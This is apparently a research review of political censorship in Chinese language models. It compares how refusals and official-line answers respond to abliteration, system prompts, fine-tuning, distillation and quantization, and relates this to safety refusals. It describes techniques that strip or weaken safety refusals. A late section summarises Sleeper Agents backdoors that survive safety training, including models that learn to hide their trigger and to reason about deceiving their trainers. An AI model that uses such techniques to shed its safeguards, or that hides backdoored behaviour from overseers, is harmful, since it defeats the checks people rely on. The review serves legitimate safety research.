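Abliteration also restored some of the facts about 1989. In Traditional characters, the original model was about as likely to affirm that the army fired on civilians in Beijing (0.57) as that it did not (0.58). The abliterated copy clearly favoured the true statement in both Chinese scripts and in English. Its average score on the three Tiananmen pairs was between +0.42 and +0.67, compared with close to zero for the original. Since abliteration adds no information about 1989, the knowledge was already in the original model but suppressed.

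On Taiwan, the scores rose by 0.21 to 0.34, but the abliterated Qwen still affirmed the main official claim, that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic, with a probability of 0.77 in Traditional characters, 0.98 in Simplified characters and 0.80 in English. It also used the government's term "political turmoil" as an ordinary name for the events of 1989, while Bolt attributed such terms to the government. When asked in Simplified characters, it leaned towards accepting both that the movement was peaceful and democratic (0.67) and that the incident was a "counter-revolutionary riot" (0.60).

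Abliteration ended all the refusals but only about two-fifths of the answers found to assert Beijing's position. Ko used two keyword lists to search 279 open answers from each model, including 36 to extra questions about the Republic of China, and an AI assistant read every answer the lists flagged. The original Qwen asserted Beijing's position in its own voice in 206 answers, and the abliterated copy did so in 118. Both counts are minimums, and the comparison is rough, because an answer could assert the position without using a listed keyword.

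It is less obvious why abliteration reduced official-line answers at all. Ko suggests that Alibaba trained them together with the refusals, in which case they may partly depend on the same direction. A difference in precision alone might also account for some of the change. Both Qwen models store most of their weights in about 2 bits, but the abliterated copy uses higher precision for 89 of the 144 matrices that the edit replaced. Precision has affected refusals in another model, Perplexity's R1 1776, which regained them when stored in 8 bits. These results may therefore not hold for the unquantized Qwen.

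### An American model as a control

NVIDIA's original Bolt affirmed that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China with a probability of 0.91 in Simplified characters, 0.06 in Traditional characters and 0.03 in English. Bolt scored at least +0.94 on the control pairs in every script, so poor Simplified Chinese can't explain the difference. A model can evidently reproduce Beijing's position even when nobody requires its developer to teach it.

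These positions most likely come from training text. Mainland writers produce most of the Simplified Chinese text about Taiwan, so the script suggests where a text was written. Ko sampled 740,000 Chinese documents from FineWeb-2, a public pretraining dataset. Among those that mention Taiwan, 14.5% of the Simplified documents and 3.9% of the Traditional ones used terms typical of Beijing's position. FineWeb-2 isn't Bolt's training data, but the pattern is consistent with the state media text that Waight and colleagues found in another public dataset.

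Ko also tried to remove the difference between the scripts by steering. A direction in the abliterated Bolt's activations reliably distinguished Traditional from Simplified prompts, but adding it at moderate strengths changed the scores by at most 0.03. Ko thinks this result fits a position learned from many passages better than a single trained behaviour such as refusal. That explanation is plausible, but steering might have worked at other layers or with another method. A second direction, built from answers that took either side, raised the scores on eight new pairs by 0.04 to 0.06, and reversing it lowered them by 0.07 to 0.11.

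The Chinese mandate may still have influenced Bolt indirectly, because NVIDIA's documentation lists post-training data generated with Chinese models, including versions of Qwen, Kimi and GLM. It may also have influenced another NVIDIA model, Nemotron Cascade 2. Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026) reports that the German company Aleph Alpha found the party line in 17% of the model's answers. Aleph Alpha connects this with about 3,500 of the 9.3 million training records, which DeepSeek and Qwen models had helped to produce.

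That is only one record in about 2,700. But ten examples were enough in Naseh and colleagues' Taiwan experiment, though in a much smaller mixture, so the records' rarity alone doesn't rule out the explanation. Retraining the NVIDIA model without those records would test it.

Bolt also has a deflection that probably comes from NVIDIA's own post-training. When Ko asked in Chinese whether it supports Taiwanese independence, both copies usually replied only that they were language models trained by NVIDIA researchers. Abliteration did not remove this reply, so a fixed deflection can survive the removal of the refusal direction even though it withholds an answer as a refusal does.

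Comparing Bolt with Qwen helps separate the influence of training text from that of the developer. Both models score lower in Simplified characters than in Traditional ones, which training text can explain. But in English, where Beijing's account is far less common in the available text, Bolt scores +0.57 and Qwen −0.15. Alibaba's training choices for Qwen probably account for much of that difference, although the two models differ in many other ways.

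### A different name and a different context

Both models' positions depend heavily on the name used for Taiwan in the question. In Simplified characters, Bolt's probability of affirming that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic was 0.91, but it fell to 0.23 when the name was "the Republic of China (Taiwan)". The same change lowered the abliterated Qwen's probability from 0.80 to 0.09 in English, but only from 0.98 to 0.80 in Simplified characters.

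Ko offers two explanations. Beijing constantly states in its own texts that Taiwan is part of China, but it has little reason to say this of the Republic of China, which it regards as having ended in 1949. The models may therefore have learned a formula about Taiwan that doesn't extend to the name "Republic of China". Alternatively, the longer name may indicate a Taiwanese source, as Traditional characters do.

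A system prompt had an even larger effect. Ko gave the abliterated Qwen a four-sentence prompt that described a user in Taiwan, stated that the Republic of China is sovereign and told the model to present Beijing's claims only as claims. The model's scores on Taiwan rose to at least +0.93, and the difference between its scores in the two Chinese scripts almost disappeared.

Much of this only shows that the model follows instructions, since the prompt supplied the answers. Ko adds that a prompt asserting the opposite would presumably work as well. The scores on 1989 also rose, to between +0.82 and +0.90, and these are more informative because the prompt didn't mention the subject. The model may have inferred from the rest of the prompt which account of Tiananmen to give.

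Qwen with edited weights still largely gave the official position on Taiwan, but a few sentences in the system prompt overrode that position. Ko did not repeat the system-prompt test on the original Qwen, which might have been harder to override.

### Three generations of Qwen

Developers themselves can also replace refusals with answers that follow the official line. Frank gave the same 16 Chinese prompts to four Qwen models from three generations. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rated how closely the answers followed the party's narrative, from 1 for neutral information to 5 for government talking points that deny established facts. The average score excludes refusals.

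| Model | Released | Refusals | Official-line score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 1 of 16 (6%) | 4.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 4 of 16 (25%) | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |

Frank concludes that steering the narrative has replaced refusal as the main form of control in this model family. A change in that direction is plausible, but the sample is small. If the four refusals had been distributed at random among the 32 responses from Qwen3-8B and one of its successors, all four would have come from Qwen3-8B about one time in 20. The larger Qwen3.5 model also gave two short stock responses that Frank counted as answers but Gemini partly classed as refusals.

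The rise in the scores is even weaker evidence. Qwen3-8B's average of 4.83 over 12 answers could come from ten fives and two fours, so the final rise to 5.00 could be a one-point change in two answers. Human raters had already judged 94% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers to the same prompts to be propaganda, which leaves little room for a later increase.

Gemini also tends to label answers as politically framed when people don't. In a related test, it classified 43 of 96 answers as evasion in line with the party, and a human rater agreed on only 14 of them. Nobody checked the Qwen3.5 models' perfect scores against human ratings. But Gemini didn't give every model high scores. It gave Zhipu's GLM-4-9B only 1.08 on the same prompts, and every model about 1.0 on matched questions about Western countries. The newest Qwen models in the test almost certainly follow the official line closely, but it's much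 less certain that they follow it more closely than the 2024 model did.

DeepSeek seems to have made a similar change in its early reasoning models. According to China Media Project (2025), DeepSeek-V3 gave complete answers to 52% of sensitive questions in Chinese, the first R1 to 30%, and the later R1-0528 to 2% (one question). R1-0528 mostly gave evasive template answers that resembled statements by party representatives. DeepSeek had made the official line far more common, but it had not removed the knowledge. Casademunt and colleagues got R1-0528 to state 92% of the facts in their test by changing the text around the question.

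### Chinese models in autumn 2026

The most recent comparisons show that developers handle politically sensitive questions differently. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) reports tests in which the evaluation company Vals AI put hundreds of these questions to Chinese, American and other models. DeepSeek's latest model often refused to answer, while other recent Chinese models rarely refused and often endorsed official positions instead.

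Aleph Alpha's benchmark, published on 28 September, contains 967 hand-picked questions on subjects sensitive in China. Jarvis AI reports that six models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot gave balanced answers between 17% and 41% of the time. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused about two-thirds of the questions. The answers it does give aren't neutral, since *Cross-Model Audit* found them more favourable to China than those of any other model it compared.

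Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 gave balanced answers 70% of the time on the benchmark, and Mistral Small, from France, did so 92% of the time. Either some unbalanced answers have causes other than a mandate, or the automated scoring is sometimes too strict. Aleph Alpha competes with Chinese developers to sell AI to governments and companies, so it has a commercial interest in showing a contrast with their models, though it has published its method and examples.

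The kind of request also affects how a model avoids a subject. Qwen3.8 Max is one of the most pro-China models in Ozerov's ranking, and few of its peers refuse political questions. But when Liu and colleagues asked it in English for help with lawful political activity, it refused 70.8% of the requests set in China and 12.5% of those set elsewhere.

Some Chinese models give answers that openly criticise the government. When Vals AI asked whether China violates human rights, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 Flash answered yes and cited extensive documentation by the United Nations, journalists and researchers. The differences between models don't follow nationality exactly. In Ozerov's ranking, South Korea's Solar Pro 4 ranks among the Chinese models, while the Chinese MiMo V2.6 Pro ranks below Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Chinese companies all face the same rules, so those rules don't necessarily produce a uniform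 official line, at least in the versions that foreigners can use.

#### Language, script and audience

Most of the models Vals AI tested were more favourable to China in Simplified Chinese than in English, Russian or Spanish, and the difference was much larger for Chinese models than for American ones. But Reporters Without Borders found almost identical results in English, French, Japanese and Mandarin when it tested three Chinese chatbots with just over 100 prompts. It was checking for refusals and answers that repeated the official line, a method that would easily miss differences in how favourable the answers were.

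Ozerov also found answers slightly more favourable to China in Simplified than in Traditional characters. The effect was much stronger in multiple-choice tests, so Ko's yes-or-no questions may overstate the difference people see in ordinary answers. Ordinary answers do sometimes differ, though. When Ko asked the abliterated Bolt three times in each script whether the Republic of China (Taiwan) is part of the People's Republic, it began with "no" all three times in Traditional characters and with "yes" twice in Simplified ones.

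An earlier study, *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025), found the same order in R1, with the most propaganda in Simplified Chinese, less in Traditional and almost none in English. This seems to contradict the near-total censorship in English that Naseh and colleagues reported. The choice of questions may explain the difference, since *Analysis of LLM Bias* also covered culture and lifestyle.

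Models may be using the language of a question to guess whom they are addressing. Vals AI tested this by telling models in the system prompt that a company in a particular country was using them. Naming a company in the United States generally made the answers less favourable to China. Running Chinese models inside coding-agent software also usually reduced refusals and official-line answers. Ozerov doesn't establish why, but the result resembles what Casademunt and colleagues got by surrounding a question with unrelated text.

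Vals AI also tested Qwen models that others had fine-tuned to be less favourable to China. Some endorsed official positions less often than the originals, but the favourable attitude still appeared at times. This is consistent with Hirundo's tests, where retraining reduced censored answers more than it reduced bias in models that judge requests.

#### Official positions on other countries

Official positions can also appear in answers to questions that would never trigger a refusal. In an example from Aleph Alpha, a Qwen 3.6 model began its answer to a question about censorship in the United States in a fairly balanced way, then ended by defending China's management of the internet. The Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS) asked Chinese models about many other countries because earlier work had asked mainly about China. According to Jarvis AI's summary of the results, answers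 on human rights, opposition and surveillance contained phrases from Beijing's diplomacy, such as non-interference in internal affairs.

### How counting refusals misjudges durability

Suppose a model refuses 25 of 100 political questions, gives the official line on 60 and answers 15 factually. After an alteration, it refuses none, gives the official line on 80 and answers 20 factually. Mandated avoidance, which includes both refusals and official-line answers, fell from 85 questions to 80, but a study that counts only refusals would report that the alteration removed all of it.

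Ko's Qwen shows that the error can vary by subject. On questions about 1989, abliteration cut refusals from 23 of 27 answers to none, so a refusal count would suggest that the political training was easy to remove. On the rest of the main set of open questions, only three of the original model's 216 answers were refusals. The same count would suggest that there was almost nothing to remove, even though Qwen affirmed Beijing's claim to Taiwan both before and after abliteration.

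Comparisons between generations have the same problem. The fall from four refusals with Qwen3-8B to none with the Qwen3.5 models mainly shows that Alibaba could release a model that answers these questions while still following the official line. It doesn't necessarily mean that Alibaba relaxed its political training. It also isn't evidence that the earlier refusals were fragile, because nobody retrained Qwen3-8B to produce Qwen3.5.

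A refusal count can also err in the other direction. When Casademunt and colleagues instructed the 8B Qwen model to be accurate, its refusals doubled but the number of facts it stated barely changed, so counting only refusals would make the model seem much more evasive. If a change made a model decline questions it had previously answered with falsehoods, the count would rise even though the model was misleading fewer people.

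Even studies that record official-line answers have to decide how to treat refusals. Vals AI lets readers count each refusal as neutral, count it as fully pro-China or leave it out. DeepSeek's latest model refuses often, so its score can vary considerably with this choice. If an alteration turned its refusals into official-line answers, its score would get worse if refusals were counted as neutral, but stay the same if they were counted as fully pro-China. Studies can avoid the choice by reporting refusals, official-line answers and correct answers separately, for the same questions before and after the alteration.

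## Safety refusals under the same tests

Refusals of harmful requests are easier to score than politically mandated avoidance. A model that stops refusing to help with a bank robbery has no official account to give instead, so it helps, deflects or writes nonsense. Developers outside China also train safety refusals, so the durability of these refusals matters there too.

The two kinds of refusal can overlap, since some politically sensitive prompts also ask for something harmful. In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) separated them by reducing politically sensitive prompts to their topics and asking each model only whether it could answer questions about those topics. A model that still refuses is avoiding the subject, because the question no longer asks for anything harmful. Most of the seven models they tested, four of which were American,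 showed some avoidance. Yadav and colleagues deliberately did not measure answers that repeat the official line.

### A few tokens deep

The idea that safety training is shallow goes back to two papers from 2024. One of them, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found a refusal direction in each of 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, including early Chinese models. Removing that direction ended most refusals in many of the models. But the Llama 2 models kept most of their refusals on one benchmark when the default system prompt was present.

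In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared safety-trained models with the pretrained models they came from. They measured how much the two models' predictions differed at each token of harmful answers, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two models assign the same probabilities to the next token and grows as those probabilities differ more. The divergence was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that, so safety training had mainly changed how answers begin.

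The opening words of a refusal were enough to prevent most harmful answers. The pretrained Llama 2 7B, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of 330 harmful instructions. When Qi and colleagues made its answers begin with a short apology and refusal, the rate fell to 2.1%. In ordinary text, people who have just refused to do something rarely go on to do it, so the model had learned in pretraining how a refusal continues.

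Qi and colleagues blame the training examples, because people don't naturally write answers that begin to help with a crime and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal never produces a harmful opening that training could penalise. Little then stops the model from complying once an answer has begun differently, and a few steps of hostile retraining can undo its refusals. DeepSeek-R1's political avoidance is similar, because it usually depends on whether the first token closes the reasoning trace.

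Later work shows that developers can make refusals deeper. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a staged training schedule lowered the probability of each token between tokens 20 and 100 of an unsafe answer 2.7 times as much as a standard method did. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that as a harmful answer gets longer, the model's activations indicate more clearly that it is harmful. This signal was strong only at the template tokens that normally introduce an answer, and weak in the answer itself.

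### Further training on harmless data

The largest test of harmless retraining appeared in November 2026. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models. Three of their five training sets contained ordinary instructions or coding requests with answers, and the other two contained school mathematics and medical exam questions. They trained most versions on only 1,600 examples.

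The researchers counted refusal as weakened if a model complied with at least 10 percentage points more of the harmful test requests than before. That happened in 84 of the 138 versions. The general instruction set Alpaca weakened refusal in all 21 LoRA runs on the seven main models, whereas mathematics weakened it in only one model and the medical questions in none. The table shows the ranges for versions with weakened refusals:

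| Model and fine-tuning | Complied before | Complied after | Separation kept at end of request | Separation kept just before answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | 0.7% | 34.0–59.0% | 1.00–1.06 | 0.27–0.34 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, all weights | 0.7% | 53.5–84.4% | 0.98–1.05 | 0.23–0.26 |
| Qwen3-8B, LoRA | 3.1% | 23.3–33.7% | 1.01–1.03 | 0.44–0.53 |
| Qwen3-8B, all weights | 3.1% | 40.6–70.8% | 1.02–1.07 | 0.32–0.41 |
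| Qwen3-32B, LoRA | 2.1% | 13.2–21.9% | 1.00–1.02 | 0.57–0.76 |

The last two columns show whether the models still represented harmful and harmless requests differently. In the LoRA rows, the first of these columns also includes versions that kept their refusals. Cao and colleagues trained probes to distinguish the two kinds of request in each original model, then applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. Separation is the difference between a probe's average scores for harmful and harmless requests, divided by the spread of the scores. A value of 1 means that fine-tuning did not change the separation.

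At the last token of the request, the separation between harmful and harmless requests was intact in every version. At the last token of the chat template, just before the answer begins, the versions with weakened refusal kept a median of 0.38 of the original separation, compared with 0.87 in the others. Most of that loss came from the harmful requests, whose scores moved towards those of the harmless ones. The gap between the two groups' average scores typically shrank to 0.53 of its original size, while the spread grew by a factor of 1.30. Dividing 0.53 by 1.30 gives about 0.41, close to the median of 0.38.

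A model can therefore start complying with more harmful requests while still detecting that they are harmful. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues on geometric grounds for a similar explanation, in which harmless fine-tuning disrupts a late step that turns recognition of harm into refusal. Frank had used the same word, "routing", for the step between detecting a political subject and responding to it.

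The probes were nearly perfect partly because the harmful and harmless requests came from different sources. On requests from new sources, the versions with weakened refusals kept a median of 0.84 of the separation between harmful and harmless requests, measured at the end of the request, so their recognition of harm wasn't completely intact. A probe can also detect information that the model doesn't use.

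This study shares one model and one training set with the political research. Casademunt and colleagues found that fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on Alpaca made it more truthful about China, and Cao and colleagues found that it also made the model comply with more harmful requests. These results are the closest available comparison of the two behaviours, and they suggest a shared weakness. But the gain in truthfulness disappeared when DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the Alpaca answers. Repeating the safety test with those answers would show whether the source of the text matters as much for safety refusals.

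*RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after LoRA fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. When Cao and colleagues trained the same model on the same problems, it still complied with at most 1.4% of harmful requests. Differences in the amount of training or the learning rate could explain the difference in results, so a dataset that is safe under one training recipe may not be safe under another.

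### Distillation

Political avoidance passed to DeepSeek's students mainly through training examples that contained it. For safety, the main concern is instead that distillation can weaken the refusals a student usually already has. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained three students on a teacher's responses to harmless instructions. All three became less safe on most benchmarks. On one benchmark, the share of requests that a student based on Google's Gemma complied with rose by 35 percentage points.

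On another benchmark, training a Qwen student with the chat template raised the success rate of attacks on it by 13.12 points, while training without the template changed the rate by no more than 0.12 points.

Distillation from a reasoning model can increase some refusals and reduce others. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), distilled models produced toxic text in response to 20.28% of ordinary prompts, compared with 17.72% for the instruction-tuned models. They refused only 8.15% of questions about events after their training data ended, when declining would have been safer. But they refused too many harmless questions about ethics. They also leaked private information less often. In one test that asked models to protect it, the distilled models leaked it 5.12% of the time, compared with 22.36% for the instruction-tuned models.

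Training a student model on explicit safety reasoning doesn't fully prevent unsafe answers. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) found that students trained this way differ from their teachers in safety, and that the gap doesn't simply follow the teacher's capability. It attributes some of the unsafe answers to the student's base model. The student's older tendencies therefore survive the new training, much as facts about Tiananmen survive political training.

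Developers can also restore lost refusals. In *ThinkSafe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek's student models and Qwen3 models write their own safe responses, filtered these with a separate safety model, and trained each model on the responses that remained. The models became substantially safer and stayed competitive at reasoning. Lee and colleagues argue that training on text from an outside teacher pulls a model further from its normal output than necessary. That would also fit Casademunt and colleagues' tests, in which honesty data written by Qwen had an advantage.

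### Directions and the reasoning trace

García-Ferrero and colleagues removed most political refusals from one large Qwen model while its safety refusal rate stayed at 99%. This shows that political refusals can be removed without removing safety refusals, but not that safety refusals can be removed on their own. Abliteration targets refusals of harmful requests, yet abliterated copies also stop refusing political questions.

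Both results would make sense if the model detected politics and harm separately but refused both through the same final step. Cao and colleagues' measurements suggest that refusals of harmful requests work this way, because the signal at the end of the request survived fine-tuning while the signal just before the answer fell along with refusals. Nobody has yet made the matching measurements for political questions on the same models.

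Reasoning models add a further complication, because the trace comes between the request and the answer. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, tested DeepSeek's 8B Llama student on 100 harmful requests that it normally refuses. They shifted its activations away from refusal and varied what happened to the reasoning trace:

| Activations shifted | Reasoning trace | Requests complied with |
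|---|---|---|
| no | original | 0% |
| yes | original, held fixed | 39% |
| yes | removed | 70% |
| yes | written during the shift | 94% |
| no | copied from the shifted run | 48% |

When the original trace stayed in place, the model still refused most requests, so the trace was helping to maintain the refusal. In the last row, a trace written during the shift was enough to make the model comply with 48% of the requests, even with normal activations.

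The reasoning trace has nearly the opposite effect on R1's political avoidance, which usually ends once R1 begins to reason. There is therefore no reason to expect that a method that ends political avoidance in this model family by restoring the reasoning would also end safety refusals.

The study covered only one model. It also included no test that removed the trace without shifting the activations, so it doesn't show that a missing trace alone would weaken safety refusals. Yang and colleagues noticed that the original traces emphasised ethical reasons and the shifted ones left them out, but they did not test whether stating those reasons caused the refusals.

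### Quantization

Perplexity's R1 1776 regained R1's political refusals when stored in 8 bits. Safety refusals have been more stable at that precision. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 51 combinations of model and storage format, and refusal rates in the 8-bit copies changed by at most 2.6 percentage points.

Lower precision caused much larger changes. In nine combinations, refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points while a standard measure of answer quality improved or fell by less than 2 points, so a company that checked only answer quality would have approved all nine. Seven of the nine used AWQ or GPTQ, two popular methods for storing weights in 4 bits.

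In every quantized copy where Kadadekar examined the refusal direction, it had a cosine similarity of more than 0.97 with the original direction. The similarity didn't distinguish the copies that had lost many refusals from the rest. So a direction can survive almost unchanged while the behaviour associated with it largely disappears.

In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) tested whether such changes come from the amount of rounding or from its exact pattern. A 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B became more cautious, complying with 34.8% of prompts written to get around refusals, compared with 45.0% for the original. It also refused more harmless prompts in the same style, so it hadn't become better at recognising harm. A 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B changed in the other direction. When a reply had already begun to comply, the copy continued into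 harmful content 24.2% of the time, up from 18.0% for the original.

Kaya then replaced the real rounding errors with random ones of the same size. These moved the results by up to several points in either direction, but their average effect was close to zero. Reversing the sign of every real rounding error reversed the direction of the change. The results therefore depended on the pattern of the errors as well as their size.

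This weakens the inference that R1's avoidance was more firmly fixed than Perplexity's retraining. An 8-bit copy contains a particular pattern of rounding errors, and another 8-bit format might have left the retraining intact. Kaya's three models were much smaller and changed only at 4 bits, so the finding is a reason to be cautious about the inference, but it doesn't explain the 8-bit copy's behavior.

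The two quantization studies also disagree about Llama-3.2-3B. Kadadekar found that its refusal rate fell by 21 to 23 points under GPTQ and AWQ, while Kaya found that the default 4-bit copy complied less often. The studies used different formats and different kinds of harmful request, and in Kaya's tests AWQ did not reproduce the change in Llama. It is therefore misleading to call a model's refusals robust or fragile under quantization without naming the format.

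### Translation

The evidence from translation is the least comparable. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) tested quantized models on harmful requests in English, Korean and Arabic. But to compare safety refusals with R1's political avoidance, researchers would need to translate harmful and political requests into the same languages and give both to the same model. Cao and colleagues' fine-tuning data was all in English.

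Attempts to extend safety to more languages can backfire. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) used responses from OpenAI's o1-mini to train other models to resist attacks in several languages. Those models became less safe, even though only 3.1% of attacks succeeded against o1-mini. One suggested cause is that models trained this way amplify small flaws in the model they learn from.

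### The case for carrying the political results over

Developers train models to make both political and safety refusals mostly in post-training, after the model has learned language and facts. In China, the same law and the same tests cover both. If the training methods are also the same, it would be surprising if one kind of refusal were durable and the other fragile.

Both behaviours also leave the underlying knowledge largely in place. A model that refuses to explain how to commit a crime can often still produce the explanation, just as Qwen can still produce facts about Liu Xiaobo. This is why so little retraining can be enough. It only has to change which answer is most likely among those the model can already give.

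Researchers can also describe both behaviours with directions in the activations, but this is weaker evidence, because they can't tell from a direction when a model learned a behaviour or how easily training could remove it.

### The case against

The directions for political and safety refusals are mostly separate. García-Ferrero and colleagues could remove political refusals from the largest model they tested while keeping its safety refusals. The smaller models lost some safety refusals too, so the argument that the two are separable applies better to some models than to others.

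The purpose of the training also differs. Chinese developers have to pass a regulator's test of how the unaltered model answers questions. Making the avoidance survive retraining or rewording doesn't help them pass. A developer who expects people to attack a model's safeguards has a reason to train against those attacks. The difference shows up in Liu and colleagues' results, where rewording overcame most of the Chinese models' refusals but far fewer of Claude's and Gemini's.

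The difference is less clear under retraining. Cao and colleagues retrained eight models from American, French and Chinese developers on harmless data, which weakened the refusals of every one. Different incentives may therefore affect how well refusals resist rewording without much affecting what further training can undo.

A third objection is that pretraining affects safety refusals and political refusals differently. Most people who write about violence or theft treat them as wrong, and refusals to take part occur naturally in ordinary text. Denying that soldiers killed protesters in 1989 conflicts with a large body of text that describes the killings. A model would therefore probably return to the facts more easily than it would abandon a safety refusal.

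This objection applies much more to false official-line answers than to political refusals. Qi and colleagues' experiment with the pretrained Llama suggests that any refusal, once begun, continues naturally. Pretraining text also doesn't always contradict the official line, because some of the available Chinese text comes from state media.

Casademunt and colleagues leave open two readings of their results. The censorship training in Chinese models may simply be weak and easy to bypass, in which case the results are little evidence about safety training. Or current models in general may be unable to resist such methods. The same methods would then also expose other behaviour that developers had trained models to hide, and the results would apply directly to safety training.

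Safety refusals weakened even when the training data was harmless and no one intended it, which supports the second reading. The evidence on reasoning traces supports treating R1 as a special case. Outsiders can't download and retrain the strongest closed models, so neither finding shows how well those models' refusals would survive.

### Backdoors that survived safety training

What earlier fine-tuning added is not always easy to remove with later training, which suggests that not all fine-tuning is shallow. The best-known example is Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), which trained models with a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger.

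According to *Sleeper Agents*, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning did not remove the backdoors. Adversarial training, in which researchers provoke the bad behaviour and train against it, could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely and so hide the behaviour better. The backdoors persisted most in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving their trainers.

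Later replications had less consistent results. One group trained five versions of Meta's Llama models, with 8 or 70 billion parameters, to repeat a hostile phrase whenever the trigger appeared. Further training on ordinary helpful and harmless answers mostly removed the backdoor from one version and failed on the other four. Training the models to talk like pirates worked on four of the five, though it somewhat weakened their other abilities. But when the researchers trained a model to talk normally again, its backdoor came back, so the pirate training had only suppressed it.

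The outcome also depended on technical choices unrelated to the behaviour, including the algorithm that adjusted the weights. In the 70B models, tripling the learning rate cut the number of steps needed to remove the backdoor by more than a factor of ten. This is a reason to be cautious about any claim that a behaviour takes a certain number of examples to remove.

Backdoors are hard to remove partly because ordinary training data doesn't contain the trigger, so nothing in that data corrects the response. Political avoidance and safety refusals have a similar structure, with the subject acting as the trigger. Yet training on 1,600 ordinary examples can weaken safety refusals.

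The amount of original training may explain some of the difference. The replicated backdoors in the 70B models came from about 470,000 examples, and more of this training generally made them more durable. Fine-tuning can therefore produce lasting behaviour, at least when the developer does a lot of it. Outsiders don't know how much political training Chinese developers used, so they can't compare it with the training behind these backdoors.

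### Knowledge that was never there

The most durable safeguard in these comparisons comes from filtering the training data, not from fine-tuning. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about hazardous biology before training so that their models would never learn it. A list of keywords flagged documents, and in one version a small classifier then checked some of the flagged ones. The stricter filter removed 8.42% of the documents in the main pretraining stage. Even with the classifier, filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

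The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests but much worse on questions about the removed subject. They withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of training meant to teach them the subject, more than ten times as much as the best post-training defences withstood.

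The difference between the two kinds of safeguard was even clearer after fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia articles that weren't chosen to teach the removed subject. The unfiltered models with post-training defences quickly recovered their knowledge of it, because those defences had suppressed the knowledge but left it in the weights. The filtered models had little to recover and showed no more knowledge of the subject than before.

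Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking resembles the models with post-training defences, since training on unrelated text raised the share of censored facts it stated from 26% to 73%. That text did not supply the facts, so the model must already have learned them.

Filtering out knowledge also has weaknesses as a safeguard. The filtered models could still answer questions when the prompt contained the relevant information, and no defence in the study withstood a combination of attacks. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms. Someone who can run a few hundred steps can probably run more, and obtaining good training text may be harder. The study tested small models without instruction tuning, using multiple-choice questions about a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge.

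Filtering doesn't seem to work as well for behaviour that requires no precise knowledge. When earlier researchers filtered toxic and harmful text from pretraining data, their models sometimes became easier to attack. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model can behave badly without learning any particular fact, while scientific knowledge depends on a small number of documents that a developer can remove. Refusing doesn't depend on particular facts either, so filtering can make some refusals unnecessary but can't replace safety training.

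They also taught models false information about the hazardous subject, hoping to make the real knowledge harder to recover. This did not convincingly improve on filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' test scores. The experiment differs from political training in many ways, but it shows that teaching a model false information does not reliably keep true information out.

The Chinese standard also requires developers to filter their training data, yet the Qwen results show that many of the forbidden facts got through. Modern Chinese history is probably harder to remove than specialised biology, because it appears in news reports, biographies and encyclopedias in many languages. Some facts may still be missing, since the 8B Qwen model left out or contradicted about a quarter of them even after honesty training. Researchers could test whether these facts are missing or suppressed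 by teaching the model a few of them and measuring how quickly it learns. It should recover suppressed facts faster than a comparable model learns facts it has never seen.
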